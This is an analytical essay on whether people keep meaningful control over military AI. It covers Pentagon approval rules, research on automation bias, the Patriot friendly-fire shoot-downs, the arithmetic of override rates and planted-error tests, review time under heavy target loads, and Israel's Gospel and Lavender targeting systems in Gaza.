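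KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes what the GAO heard from officials on ten AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems in an operational environment. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after fielding. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and some of these ten were at an early stage, so the survey can't measure how common the problems are. The answers on monitoring are still worrying, because monitoring is how an army would discover that field conditions no longer match test conditions.

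Responsibility for testing may also move closer to the people who want the weapons. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a plan for a new military command for autonomous warfare and a new way of buying its equipment, with an emphasis on rapid testing and fielding. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own budget and authority over operational tests. Such a command would want to know whether a drone finds launchers, since its own troops would depend on it, but would have a weaker motive to count how often the drone mistakes farm lorries for launchers.

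### Approval under Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which contains the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", requires further approval for some autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version requires a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

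These officials check, among other things, that the weapon's design leaves room for human judgment, that testers have a plan or, later, results, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. They also check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will stop or ask an operator if it can't.

Many weapons are exempt from the senior review. They include missiles that home in on a target a person has selected, and supervised weapons that protect crewed ships or bases from sudden attack, if they fire at objects and not at people. Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way are also exempt, as are systems, such as jammers, that only disable equipment without lethal or physical force. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review but not the legal review. The drone over the valley fits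 none of the exemptions, so in peacetime it would have to pass both reviews.

The senior officials see mostly paperwork. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who explained the update to Breaking Defense (2023), said that a working group gathers the information and puts "the paper package together" for them. The officials can send back an incomplete package, but they are unlikely to discover on their own that the test range had no farm lorries.

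It is also unclear how often anyone has used the procedure. In 2019, seven years after the first version, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to undergo it. Either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review, or officials had waived it each time. Outsiders can't tell which, and the two explanations would have very different implications for the procedure.

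Later changes to a weapon are another weak point. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the original approval no longer covers it. This sensible rule would apply to a drone that the army moves from desert to farmland. But it depends on someone noticing that a change is large enough, and the people best placed to notice usually want to use the new version soon.

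The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster, but it also calls for all AI that national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A drone with no radio link can hardly meet that definition during its flight, though it might if "corrective action" includes repairing the software afterwards. The update could therefore either forbid such weapons or change nothing for them.

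### Buying targeting software

Software that only recommends targets usually falls outside the directive, as the Army's 2020 exercise showed. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain of software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Until the Pentagon adopts that proposal, its ordinary software-buying process is one of the main points at which someone could ask in advance how people will supervise a targeting program.

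Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, a procedure the Pentagon designed for quick and repeated releases. They followed a hypothetical program, which combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a person, through the planning phase. At each step they checked whether official documents gave buyers clear instructions on data, testing, cybersecurity, upkeep after fielding, and human oversight, and rated the guidance on each subject as explicit, partial or absent. For comparison, they did the same with a hypothetical program that plans fuel-efficient flights.

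The rules were generally sufficient for the flight planner. For the targeting program, only the guidance on testing was explicit, and even that depended on supplementary documents that a buyer might overlook. Human oversight was rated "partial". The Pentagon has published many principles about accountability and the ability to switch a system off, but the pathway requires no oversight plan and has no checkpoint to verify that operators can supervise or override the program. A project could pass through planning without anyone writing down the program's limits or asking how many seconds the officer with the truck on the screen would have for each request.

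Two of the other gaps affect control after fielding. The rules set no clear point at which falling accuracy should trigger retraining or a new approval, so a team might treat a changed model as a routine update. They also don't clearly require a record linking each release to the data and model behind it. Without one, investigators might be unable to tell after a bad strike whether the cause was a software fault or tampering with the training data.

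Lugo and Davis studied what the documents require, not what project offices do. One of them made all the ratings, the program was imaginary, and the documents dated from November 2025 or earlier. The Pentagon has since tightened some rules. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since September 2026 developers must record the models and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, and that a person must approve AI-written changes to safety-critical functions. These rules deal mostly with AI as a programming tool, and a fully documented targeting program could still give its user only half a minute per target.

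### Rules of engagement and mission parameters

Commanders make the last decisions before launch. Rules of engagement tell troops when and against whom they may use force. Mission parameters limit a single mission by target type, area, duration and number of engagements. The UN drafts of 2025 call for limits like these. Trabucco thinks such limits can do more than a last-minute intervention. Commanders know the area much better than the designers did, but they rarely know exactly how the weapon will perform or how the area may change while the weapon is in flight.

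A simple calculation shows how much the limits matter. The expected number of wrong engagements is

N = r × A × T × p

where r is the number of civilian vehicles that appear per square kilometre per hour, A is the area in square kilometres, T is the time in hours, and p is the chance that the weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target and attacks it. Suppose that five civilian vehicles appear per square kilometre per hour, and that the drone misidentifies one in a thousand. Over 10 km² for six hours it encounters 300 civilian vehicles, so N is 0.3, or about three wrong attacks in every ten missions. Over 2 km² for one hour it encounters ten, and N is 0.01, one wrong attack in a hundred missions.

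The smaller mission is thirty times safer for civilians, but it also finds fewer targets. If enemy launchers appear at a rate of 0.1 per square kilometre per hour, the large mission should find six and the small one 0.2. Both would then average one wrong attack for every twenty launchers found. Shrinking a mission reduces the harm it does, but an army that flies thirty small missions to find as many launchers should expect the same total harm as from one large mission. The ratio improves only when commanders choose places and times with few civilians and many targets.

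| Mission | Civilian vehicles per km² per hour | Area and time | Expected wrong engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, by day | 5 | 10 km², 6 hours | 0.3 |
| Small, by day | 5 | 2 km², 1 hour | 0.01 |
| Large, by night | 0.5 | 10 km², 6 hours | 0.03 |
| Small, during an evacuation | 100 | 2 km², 1 hour | 0.2 |

The night mission shows how a commander can reduce the danger by choosing the hour well. In the evacuation, traffic is heavier than estimated, so a mission planned at 0.01 becomes twenty times as dangerous, even though the drone and its orders stay the same.

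The formula counts vehicles, so a bus counts the same as a van. It leaves out bystanders who die when the drone correctly hits a launcher, and it doesn't measure whether a launcher was worth the risk. It also treats p as a fixed property of the drone, although p comes from tests in other places and mistakes tend to come in clusters. If the valley's farmers all use a model of trailer that the software confuses with a launcher, p might be one in ten, and the large mission would produce 30 wrong attacks. A limit on the number of engagements protects against errors in p, because a drone allowed two attacks can make at most two mistakes.

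### Can a weapon carry out its user's will unsupervised?

If commanders can shape an attack this much beforehand, they may not need to supervise it live. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) argues that weapons no one can recall or redirect after launch can still be under meaningful human control. He regards Roff and Moyes's demand for control over each attack as a disguised ban that would also cover anti-missile defences and perhaps shells that scatter over an area.

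Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "firing loop", in which somebody carries out an attack, and the "policy loop", in which somebody sets the rules that the weapon follows. For Wood, control depends on the policy loop. He describes an anti-tank weapon that detects armour by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations, and can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A competent user keeps it away from building sites and farmland, or launches it at night, when farmers have stopped work but tanks are still in the field. The user can also require several sensors to agree, or load a list of markings that the weapon must not strike. Each restriction rules out some outcomes, until the weapon's behaviour closely matches the user's intentions.

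Wood calls this a *will-extending* system. The user forms an intention, such as destroying every armoured vehicle in one grid square, and the machine carries it out. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building that enemies are firing from can't control where the fragments go, and may hit a civilian nobody knew about. He concludes that the soldier controls the grenade but not every outcome, and that the same is true of the user of an autonomous weapon.

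Decision-support software can instead be a *will-offloading* system. The machine's recommendation comes first, and automation bias can then displace the person's own judgment. A strike that a human approved on the software's recommendation may therefore be less of a human decision than an autonomous strike that a human only planned. The officer with the yellow box fits this description fairly well. The two kinds of system can also be used together. A commander may send an autonomous weapon to a certain grid square because targeting software ranked it first, and the weapon then carries out a choice that the commander had already left to the software.

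Wood limits his argument to cases where the user understands the weapon well enough to foresee what it will probably do, the weapon does not keep learning in the field, and everyone involved acts in good faith. He adds that precautions should increase with the time and distance between launch and impact, and that some autonomous weapons may be unacceptable for other reasons. He uses the word "control" very broadly, holding that a person who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and is using it criminally. If so, a weapon can be under meaningful control even when nobody has any idea whom it will kill. The law and the user's competence then have to provide the protection that campaigners expected from control.

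Mission limits work best against dangers that somebody has thought of. The user in Wood's example knows about bulldozers and can plan around them. Only crude limits, such as a cap on the number of attacks, can guard against a trailer that testers never photographed, because such limits work even when the user doesn't know what will go wrong.

The theory has more difficulty when circumstances change after launch. Wood rightly replies that they can change even while a bullet is in the air, but a bullet flies for about a second and the drone for hours. If the brigade launches the drone at six in the morning and the two sides agree a ceasefire at noon, at half past twelve the drone could still destroy a launcher whose crew have stopped fighting. It would have followed the officer's orders exactly, but the officer would no longer want the strike. A weapon without a communications link extends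 the will its user had at launch, so the argument is persuasive when the flight lasts ten minutes but weak when it lasts a day.

### Late overrides

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, claims in another article for West Point's Modern War Institute that in combat a person who can override the machine at the last moment is the least trustworthy safeguard against its errors. The operator has little time, is under stress, and often has no more information than the software.

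Santoro gives the example of soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked one to a threat. They look at how it moves, when it appears, and whether it behaves unlike the local traffic. He argues that if these cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into a model, and if they aren't, the soldier is guessing. Either way, somebody has to decide how many missed attackers to accept in exchange for fewer dead civilians. He thinks commanders, lawyers and politicians should decide this beforehand, so that it doesn't depend on which soldier is on duty and how tired that soldier is.

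Santoro answers the objection that every battle is different by asking why one frightened person with a few seconds would do better in a situation too new for a model trained on a great deal of data. He would keep people on the battlefield to watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as a drift in the pattern of attacks, and to step in then, rather than to second-guess single decisions.

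US doctrine may be moving in a similar direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, says that an April revision describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Santoro is right that a rushed approval by someone with no extra information adds little. Trabucco's Reaper operator had fifteen seconds and probably saw only what the drone was transmitting. But Santoro presents no measurements of how often operators catch errors, and his reply about novelty overlooks a difference in how people and software fail. Suppose a farm lorry drives through the valley with irrigation pipes stacked at an angle, like rocket tubes. Recognition software will usually give it a score anyway, perhaps a high one,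 unless engineers have trained it to reject unfamiliar objects. A person may not know what the lorry is either, but can find the scene odd and wait. Not firing is often a good response to confusion, and choosing it takes no special insight.

A monitor who watches for patterns can't spot one until several attacks have gone wrong. On the large mission over the valley, a well-briefed monitor would expect about one attack an hour, nearly all of them on launchers. If the unfamiliar trailers push p up to one in ten, the drone makes about six attacks in the first hour, five of them on farmers. The monitor would probably notice and stop it, which is better than having nobody there, but several families would be dead by then. Someone who checked each target would have had a chance to save the first family.

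Overrides are also more valuable when circumstances change, because the news often reaches a person and not the machine. An operator may hear of a ceasefire by radio, or a neighbouring unit may call to warn that refugees are on the road. Santoro's argument does not cover these cases, because it concerns operators who have no more information than the system. To act on the news, the operator needs a working link to the drone, which many of these drones lack. If a drone is out of contact, its attack can be cancelled only by something set before launch, such as a timer that brings it down in an empty field after an hour.

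## Whether operators can judge a machine's recommendation

An operator with a working link can cancel an attack, but first has to notice that something is wrong. Similarly, the officer with the truck on the screen can reject the request, but has good grounds to do so only if they know something that the software missed or got wrong.

*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, sets out six dimensions of human control that a NATO research team developed. A user needs freedom to choose among courses of action, some means of changing what the system does, and enough time. The user also has to understand the situation, understand the system, and be able to predict how it will behave. All six are matters of degree. Diplomats use the phrase "nominal human control" for cases where a person has too little of them and is there mainly to satisfy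 a policy.

### What a well-founded objection requires

An officer needs information from outside the software to judge its recommendation. An officer who sees only a still image with a yellow box can check only whether the object in the box looks like a truck. Finding out whether it carries ammunition or food takes another source, such as a second drone or a call to a nearby unit. The software may also have left out options. War on the Rocks (2026) describes classic automation bias as a commander seeing several plausible targets and giving too much weight to the one the system recommends. If the system has already narrowed the options, the commander never sees the alternatives, and doubting the top recommendation doesn't reveal them.

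The officer also has to know how the software tends to fail. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, note that performance can drop rapidly outside the training conditions, and that differences a person would consider irrelevant can cause the drop. Maven's early training images, for example, came from the Middle East, and it worked badly when US forces used it to follow refugees in Ukraine after the Russian invasion, according to ARI, a US policy organisation. Developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine. Maven's yellow boxes looked the same as ever in those first weeks, so an officer who didn't know where the training images came from would have had little reason to doubt them.

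Some objections depend on skills that people lose without practice. Someone who has examined thousands of unmarked images may see that a truck's suspension is too high for a full load. An interface can help by showing the software's confidence score, because otherwise a box drawn at 55 percent confidence looks the same as one drawn at 99 percent. But the score helps only if it matches the software's real accuracy, and in unfamiliar terrain it may not.

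### Errors in a simulated cockpit

People make two kinds of mistake with automated aids. In an omission error, they miss a problem because the aid raised no alarm. In a commission error, they follow a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. The psychologist Linda Skitka measured both in a 1999 experiment with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) treated the experiment as a warning about modern cockpits. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

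Eighty students operated a simple flight simulator. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half also had an aid that announced these events and showed how to respond. The experimenters told this group that the aid made mistakes but the gauges and the map were always correct. Across 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a false instruction six times.

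| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 with a false instruction | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students without the aid received no false instructions, so they had almost no chance to make the errors counted in the third row. Students with the aid obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions, although the gauges or the map would have shown that each one was wrong. They did so even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent. Students who felt more strongly that the aid had relieved them of responsibility also made more commission errors.

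The group with the aid still did better overall, giving about eleven more correct responses than the group without it when the aid was right and about six fewer when the aid was wrong. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake does. It is fine if a false instruction only makes someone press the wrong button, but in targeting, a commission error can be a strike on a family's car, and finding a few more ammunition trucks doesn't obviously make up for that.

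Students earning course credit aren't professionals, but Skitka reports that professional pilots in a related NASA simulation showed the same bias.

### Experiments with military decisions

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or to an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

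People with the least background in AI changed their answers 20 percent of the time after AI advice. The rate was 25 percent for people with a middling background and 16 percent for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to produce the most reliance on the machine, which is a concern for an army that gives its operators half a day of training. People who got every practice round right switched 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. Much of the advice was correct, so switching wasn't always a mistake, and these rates are a better measure of how much people relied on the machine than of how often it misled them.

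*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds where the AI contradicted their first answer, and civilians did so in 9.0 percent. When only the rounds with wrong advice were counted, and the results were adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the figures were 8.3 and 18.2 percent. Cadets also switched answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description made little difference to civilians.

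The cadets were no better than civilians at accepting right advice. They rejected it in 44.4 percent of these rounds, compared with 45.1 percent for civilians. The published counts imply that when the AI could have corrected a cadet's mistake, the cadet rejected its advice roughly four times in five. So the cadets resisted wrong advice largely by sticking to their first answer, whatever the machine recommended. This protects them from some errors but doesn't show that they could tell good advice from bad. Kahn and her co-authors acknowledge that they can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer, and they didn't test omission errors.

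The AI in these experiments was also wrong far more often than any tool an army would want to buy. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer whose software has been right 200 times in a row has good reason to stop checking it, so these experiments may understate automation bias with a reliable system.

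For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information about the recommendation eliminated this difference. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but that this is one study with clear limitations.

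The experiment measured which of two sources of advice soldiers were more likely to believe. That alone can't establish whether they would catch a bad recommendation from either. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study, wondered whether soldiers behave differently when researchers are watching, given reports from Gaza of approvals in as little as 20 seconds.

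Research outside the military also finds that people rely on AI both too little and too much. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a review in which under-reliance was more common than over-reliance. It also cites a study of judges who ignored useful advice on bail, and another of doctors who abandoned correct diagnoses to agree with the software.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the participants' tasks differed. Skitka's students had to take their attention off steering to check the aid. In the experiments with aircraft and strikes, people had one question to answer and no other task. An operations room with forty requests waiting is probably more like Skitka's simulator.

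### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

US Patriot batteries entered the 2003 invasion of Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks. Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* explains that they had to operate with a good deal of autonomy to respond fast enough to such attacks, and that this required their crews to trust the automation.

On 23 March a British Tornado, ZG710, was flying back to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery wrongly classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules of engagement therefore allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, as The Cove's *Lessons Learned Blue Blue Air Defence Capabilities* recounts. The operator had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire. The Patriot's missile killed both men on board the Tornado, Kevin Main and David Williams.

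Military aircraft transmit a coded "identification friend or foe" signal so that their own side won't shoot at them. According to The National Interest's *Fact*, the British eventually blamed a fault in the Tornado's signal, while an unofficial account blamed the Patriot's classification. Both could be true if the software made a mistake and the signal that might have corrected it was missing.

The Army responded by having crews keep their launchers on standby, so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before any launch. In early April, a Patriot unit mistook another friendly aircraft for a missile. The tactical director, who was in charge of engagements, ordered the launchers to "ready" to prepare for a possible launch. That order triggered an automatic launch, and the missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist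 who wrote *Patriot Wars* for the think tank CNAS, concluded that the director either didn't know the order would have this effect or forgot it under pressure.

MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) mentions a third incident, in which a US jet fired on a Patriot radar.

Hawley was on the Army Research Laboratory team that studied the accidents. In *Not by Widgets Alone*, published in Armed Forces Journal, he writes that the team was careful not to blame the crews too much. It traced their failings to decisions that software engineers, testers, trainers and unit commanders had made years before. In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding similarly attributes these and other military accidents to flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software.

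Operators can also be wrong to distrust a machine. In 1988 the Aegis system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board.

Bode found that states had come to accept a reduced human role in air defence. According to ARI's summary, *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), by Bode and Tom Watts, argues that control can therefore exist in doctrine but be empty in practice. Bode and Watts think real control requires operators to understand how the system selects targets, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise the output instead of deferring to it. In the second Patriot accident, the tactical director didn't understand the system well enough to foresee what the order would do. In the first,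 the crew had neither an accurate picture of the sky nor a realistic chance to check the classification.

New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* describes a later case of the confusion seen with the Patriots. In December 2024 a US Navy ship in the Red Sea mistook an American Super Hornet for a Houthi missile and shot it down. Both aviators ejected safely.

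### Why the override rate proves nothing

An armed force could answer these worries by pointing out that its officers regularly reject the software's recommendations. Taken alone, the number says almost nothing about how well they review them. Suppose that the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and that reviewers reject a share *d* of the wrong recommendations and a share *f* of the right ones. Then

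override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

The override rate combines the errors that reviewers catch with the good recommendations they reject. If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong and d is the share of those errors that reviewers catch, then e × (1 − d) of all cases end in a wrong approval. That share can vary widely while the override rate stays the same.

Suppose unit A has mediocre software (e = 0.10) and inattentive reviewers (d = 0.2, f = 0.01), and unit B has better software (e = 0.03) and excellent reviewers (d = 0.9, f = 0.002). For every 1,000 recommendations, the results are roughly as follows.

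| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 30 |
| Wrong ones rejected | 20 | 27 |
| Right ones rejected | 9 | 2 |
| Override rate | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Wrong ones approved | 80 (8%) | 3 (0.3%) |

Both units could truthfully report that their officers overrule the machine in 2.9 percent of cases, but Unit A approves more than 25 times as many wrong strikes as the other. An officer who rejected 29 of every thousand requests at random would have the same override rate.

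Changes in the rate at which reviewers reject recommendations are just as ambiguous. If it falls from 5 percent to 2, the software may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped looking. Civilian designers face the same difficulty. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a paper on software that recommends houses to buyers, advises tracking how often people accept a recommendation together with how well the house suited them afterwards. The military equivalent is finding out what each strike hit, which is much harder than asking buyers whether a house suited them.

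### Tests with planted errors

Testers can measure *d* directly by mixing recommendations they know to be wrong into the ordinary stream, without telling reviewers which ones they are, and counting how many get rejected. They can measure *f* the same way with recommendations they know to be right. Skitka's simulator worked on this principle, with its six silences and six false instructions. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a similar method as the usual test of appropriate trust, in which researchers vary a tool's trustworthiness and measure how much people rely on it. Airports also do something like this when they project images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags.

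Once testers know *d* and *f*, the override rate becomes useful, because the formula can be turned round to estimate how often the software errs:

e = (override rate − f) / (d − f)

For unit A this gives (0.029 − 0.01) / (0.2 − 0.01) = 0.10, which is the correct error rate. The commander would learn that one recommendation in ten is wrong and that reviewers miss four in five of those errors.

If the planted errors are cruder than the real ones, such as a bus labelled as a tank, reviewers will catch nearly all of them and the estimate will make the software look better than it is. The best material is probably the software's own past mistakes, such as pictures of farm lorries that it mistook for launchers. Planting errors too often also skews the estimate, because reviewers who meet one every ten minutes stay more alert than they would if they met only a real error once a week.

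A good test also needs many cases. To be 95 percent confident that a reviewer catches at least 95 percent of errors, testers must see the reviewer catch 59 planted errors without missing any. If one in every 50 recommendations contains a planted error, the test needs about 3,000 recommendations.

Planting errors in live operations is dangerous because a reviewer who misses one has approved a strike on the wrong target. The software would have to block the order automatically, and someone would have to be certain that the block worked. Running the test in an exercise avoids this risk, but the reviewers then know it is an exercise. There appears to be no public record of an armed force testing its targeting staff with planted errors, so outsiders cannot know *d* for any system in use.

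### Remedies and what they cost

Skitka's team tested several simple remedies on 144 students in a second simulator experiment. They told some students that they must verify every instruction, showed some the word "Verify" next to each one, and gave some a second crew member to share the monitoring. None of these measures significantly reduced errors. Explaining to students how people come to over-rely on such aids, and how to avoid it, cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six.

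The gain is worthwhile for a short briefing, but the students still obeyed more than 40 percent of the false instructions, and the briefing had no effect on omission errors. The measures that failed are at least as instructive, because organisations tend to add a stern instruction and a second person after an accident. Alberdi et al. (2009) also caution that the favoured responses, training and changes of procedure, don't address all the causes of apparent over-reliance.

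Practice with feedback may work better than warnings. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people predicted from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was right. They improved steadily over repeated trials, even when the researchers had reversed the scores so that high confidence meant low accuracy. Targeting staff seldom get such clear feedback. After a strike on a truck thought to carry ammunition, perhaps nobody checks whether it did, and the officer who approved the strike learns nothing. An army could provide feedback through exercises on old cases with known outcomes, and could have analysts regularly work without the software to keep up their skill. Both take people away from the operations room, and the exercises have to be repeated when an update changes how the software fails.

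Another approach is to show the officer the image without its box and ask what the object is before revealing the software's answer. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) recommends "forcing functions" of this general kind, such as requiring users to consider why a recommendation might be wrong. Users may resent them. In one experiment the paper cites, people handled the AI's mistakes best under the conditions they liked and trusted least.

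Judging each request before seeing the machine's recommendation is also slower. If it takes two minutes per request instead of half a minute, the forty requests on the officer's screen take 80 minutes instead of 20, and some of the trucks will have driven off. In the West Point task, cadets also answered before seeing the advice, and they then rejected a lot of correct advice. It is probably sensible to reserve the method for strikes near civilians and a random sample of the rest, which would also give the army regular data on how well its officers judge without help.

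Showing operators an AI's uncertainty has been disappointing so far. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes a study in which showing the AI's confidence for each task brought people's trust closer to the system's real reliability but didn't improve their results. Explanations can even do harm. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* reports research in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent and relied on it more, even when it was wrong. So the finding that extra detail made Israeli personnel as willing to trust software as human analysts isn't necessarily reassuring. If detail makes officers more likely to approve any strike, they will approve more wrong ones too.

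A more useful display would probably show the state of the evidence and leave out the argument for the conclusion. It could show the officer that the identification of the truck rests on a single blurred frame from the previous evening, and that no other sensor has confirmed it. The officer would then have a good reason to ask for another drone pass, though that might take ten minutes and give the truck time to leave.

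## How speed and the number of targets weaken human review

An extra drone pass over the truck takes ten minutes, and an officer with forty requests waiting can seldom spare them. The average time for each request comes from a simple division. If n reviewers work h hours a day and the software produces m targets a day, each target gets

t = n × h / m

Ten reviewers on ten-hour shifts have a combined 6,000 minutes a day. That allows two hours for each of 50 targets, twelve minutes for each of 500, and little more than a minute for each of 5,000. Software can multiply the number of targets within weeks, but it doesn't add reviewers or hours. An army that wants to keep its reviews thorough has to train more reviewers or let requests wait, and some targets will move while they wait. Shortening the reviews is easier, because nothing visibly goes wrong that day.

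The work also changes from building a case to checking one. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, describes how Israeli intelligence officers used to mark a person for attack at home. They cross-checked the evidence that this was a senior fighter, found the address, and established when the person was there. An officer who had done that work knew where the evidence was weak, unlike a reviewer who receives a finished file from software. The reviewer also has to find a reason not to strike, rather than a reason to strike, and the file usually leaves that reason out.

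### Inherent and induced scarcity of time

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes inherent from induced shortages of time. A shortage is inherent when the threat sets the deadline, as an incoming missile does. It is induced when commanders expect people to keep pace with a machine, even though the enemy's actions would have left them more time.

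Amoroso and colleagues use nuclear early warning as an example of inherent scarcity. A nuclear missile usually lands less than 30 minutes after launch. In that time, a government has to detect it, decide whether the alarm is real and choose a response. Supporters of AI in early warning hope that it will detect launches sooner and give leaders more time to decide. Amoroso and colleagues doubt this, because checking the AI's answer also takes time. If software cuts detection from five minutes to one but officials need six extra minutes to confirm its finding, leaders have two minutes less.

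Even a highly accurate nuclear warning system needs human checks. If the system examined one suspicious signal a day and mistook one harmless signal in 10,000 for an attack, it would raise a false alarm about once in 27 years. No state has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so every alarm to date would have been false. The software may also make mistakes that no person would make, and officials may not be able to work out in a few minutes why it raised an alarm. The law is unsettled on whether an honest mistake would excuse a state that struck back after a false alarm.

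When a threat limits the time to decide, a military can make some judgements earlier, such as checking for airliners before it switches a missile-defence battery to automatic fire, or it can make waiting less dangerous. No advance judgement could safely replace a leader's decision to use nuclear weapons. But a state with forces that can survive a first strike, such as submarines, has less need to act on an alarm that might be false.

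Induced scarcity has a more direct remedy, since the people who imposed the pace can relax it. An army can limit the number of targets per reviewer, stop judging staff by output, or hold requests until someone has time to review them. Amoroso and colleagues recommend software that slows people down at important decisions, a clear division of responsibility along the chain of command, and training in scepticism. They want states to write these measures into a treaty or, failing that, into military manuals. These measures would help, but software that forces a pause does little for reviewers whose superiors still count how many targets they clear.

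Asking what would happen if the review took ten more minutes shows which kind of shortage an officer faces. The shortage is inherent if a missile would hit a barracks in that time, and induced if the queue would only get longer. The truck under the trees falls in between. It may drive off with its ammunition, which is a real loss, but it probably endangers nobody during those ten minutes.

### The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

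After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people in Israel, the Israeli military bombed Gaza at a much higher rate than in earlier campaigns. The figures below come from +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, and the daily averages are calculated from them.

| Campaign in Gaza | Targets attacked | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
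| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| October to November 2023 | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

Intelligence officers told the magazine that the air force ran out of targets of military value in the campaigns of 2014 and 2021. One reason it didn't run out in 2023 may be the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a program that generates lists of targets, including tunnels, tower blocks and the family homes of suspected fighters. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the military had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in 2021 the machine produced 100 in one day. That is about 730 times the old rate. A member of the targeting division said that the work was "like a factory", with no time to examine a target in depth, and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated.

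Lavender rates people instead of buildings. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), it scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and officers set the score above which a person can become a target. It probably uses "positive unlabelled learning", in which engineers supply data on known fighters and on a large population they know little about, and the program looks for people who resemble the fighters. Sharing a chat group with a suspect or changing phones often may raise someone's score, though people change phones in wartime for many innocent reasons. Another tool, Where's Daddy?, alerts operators when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home.

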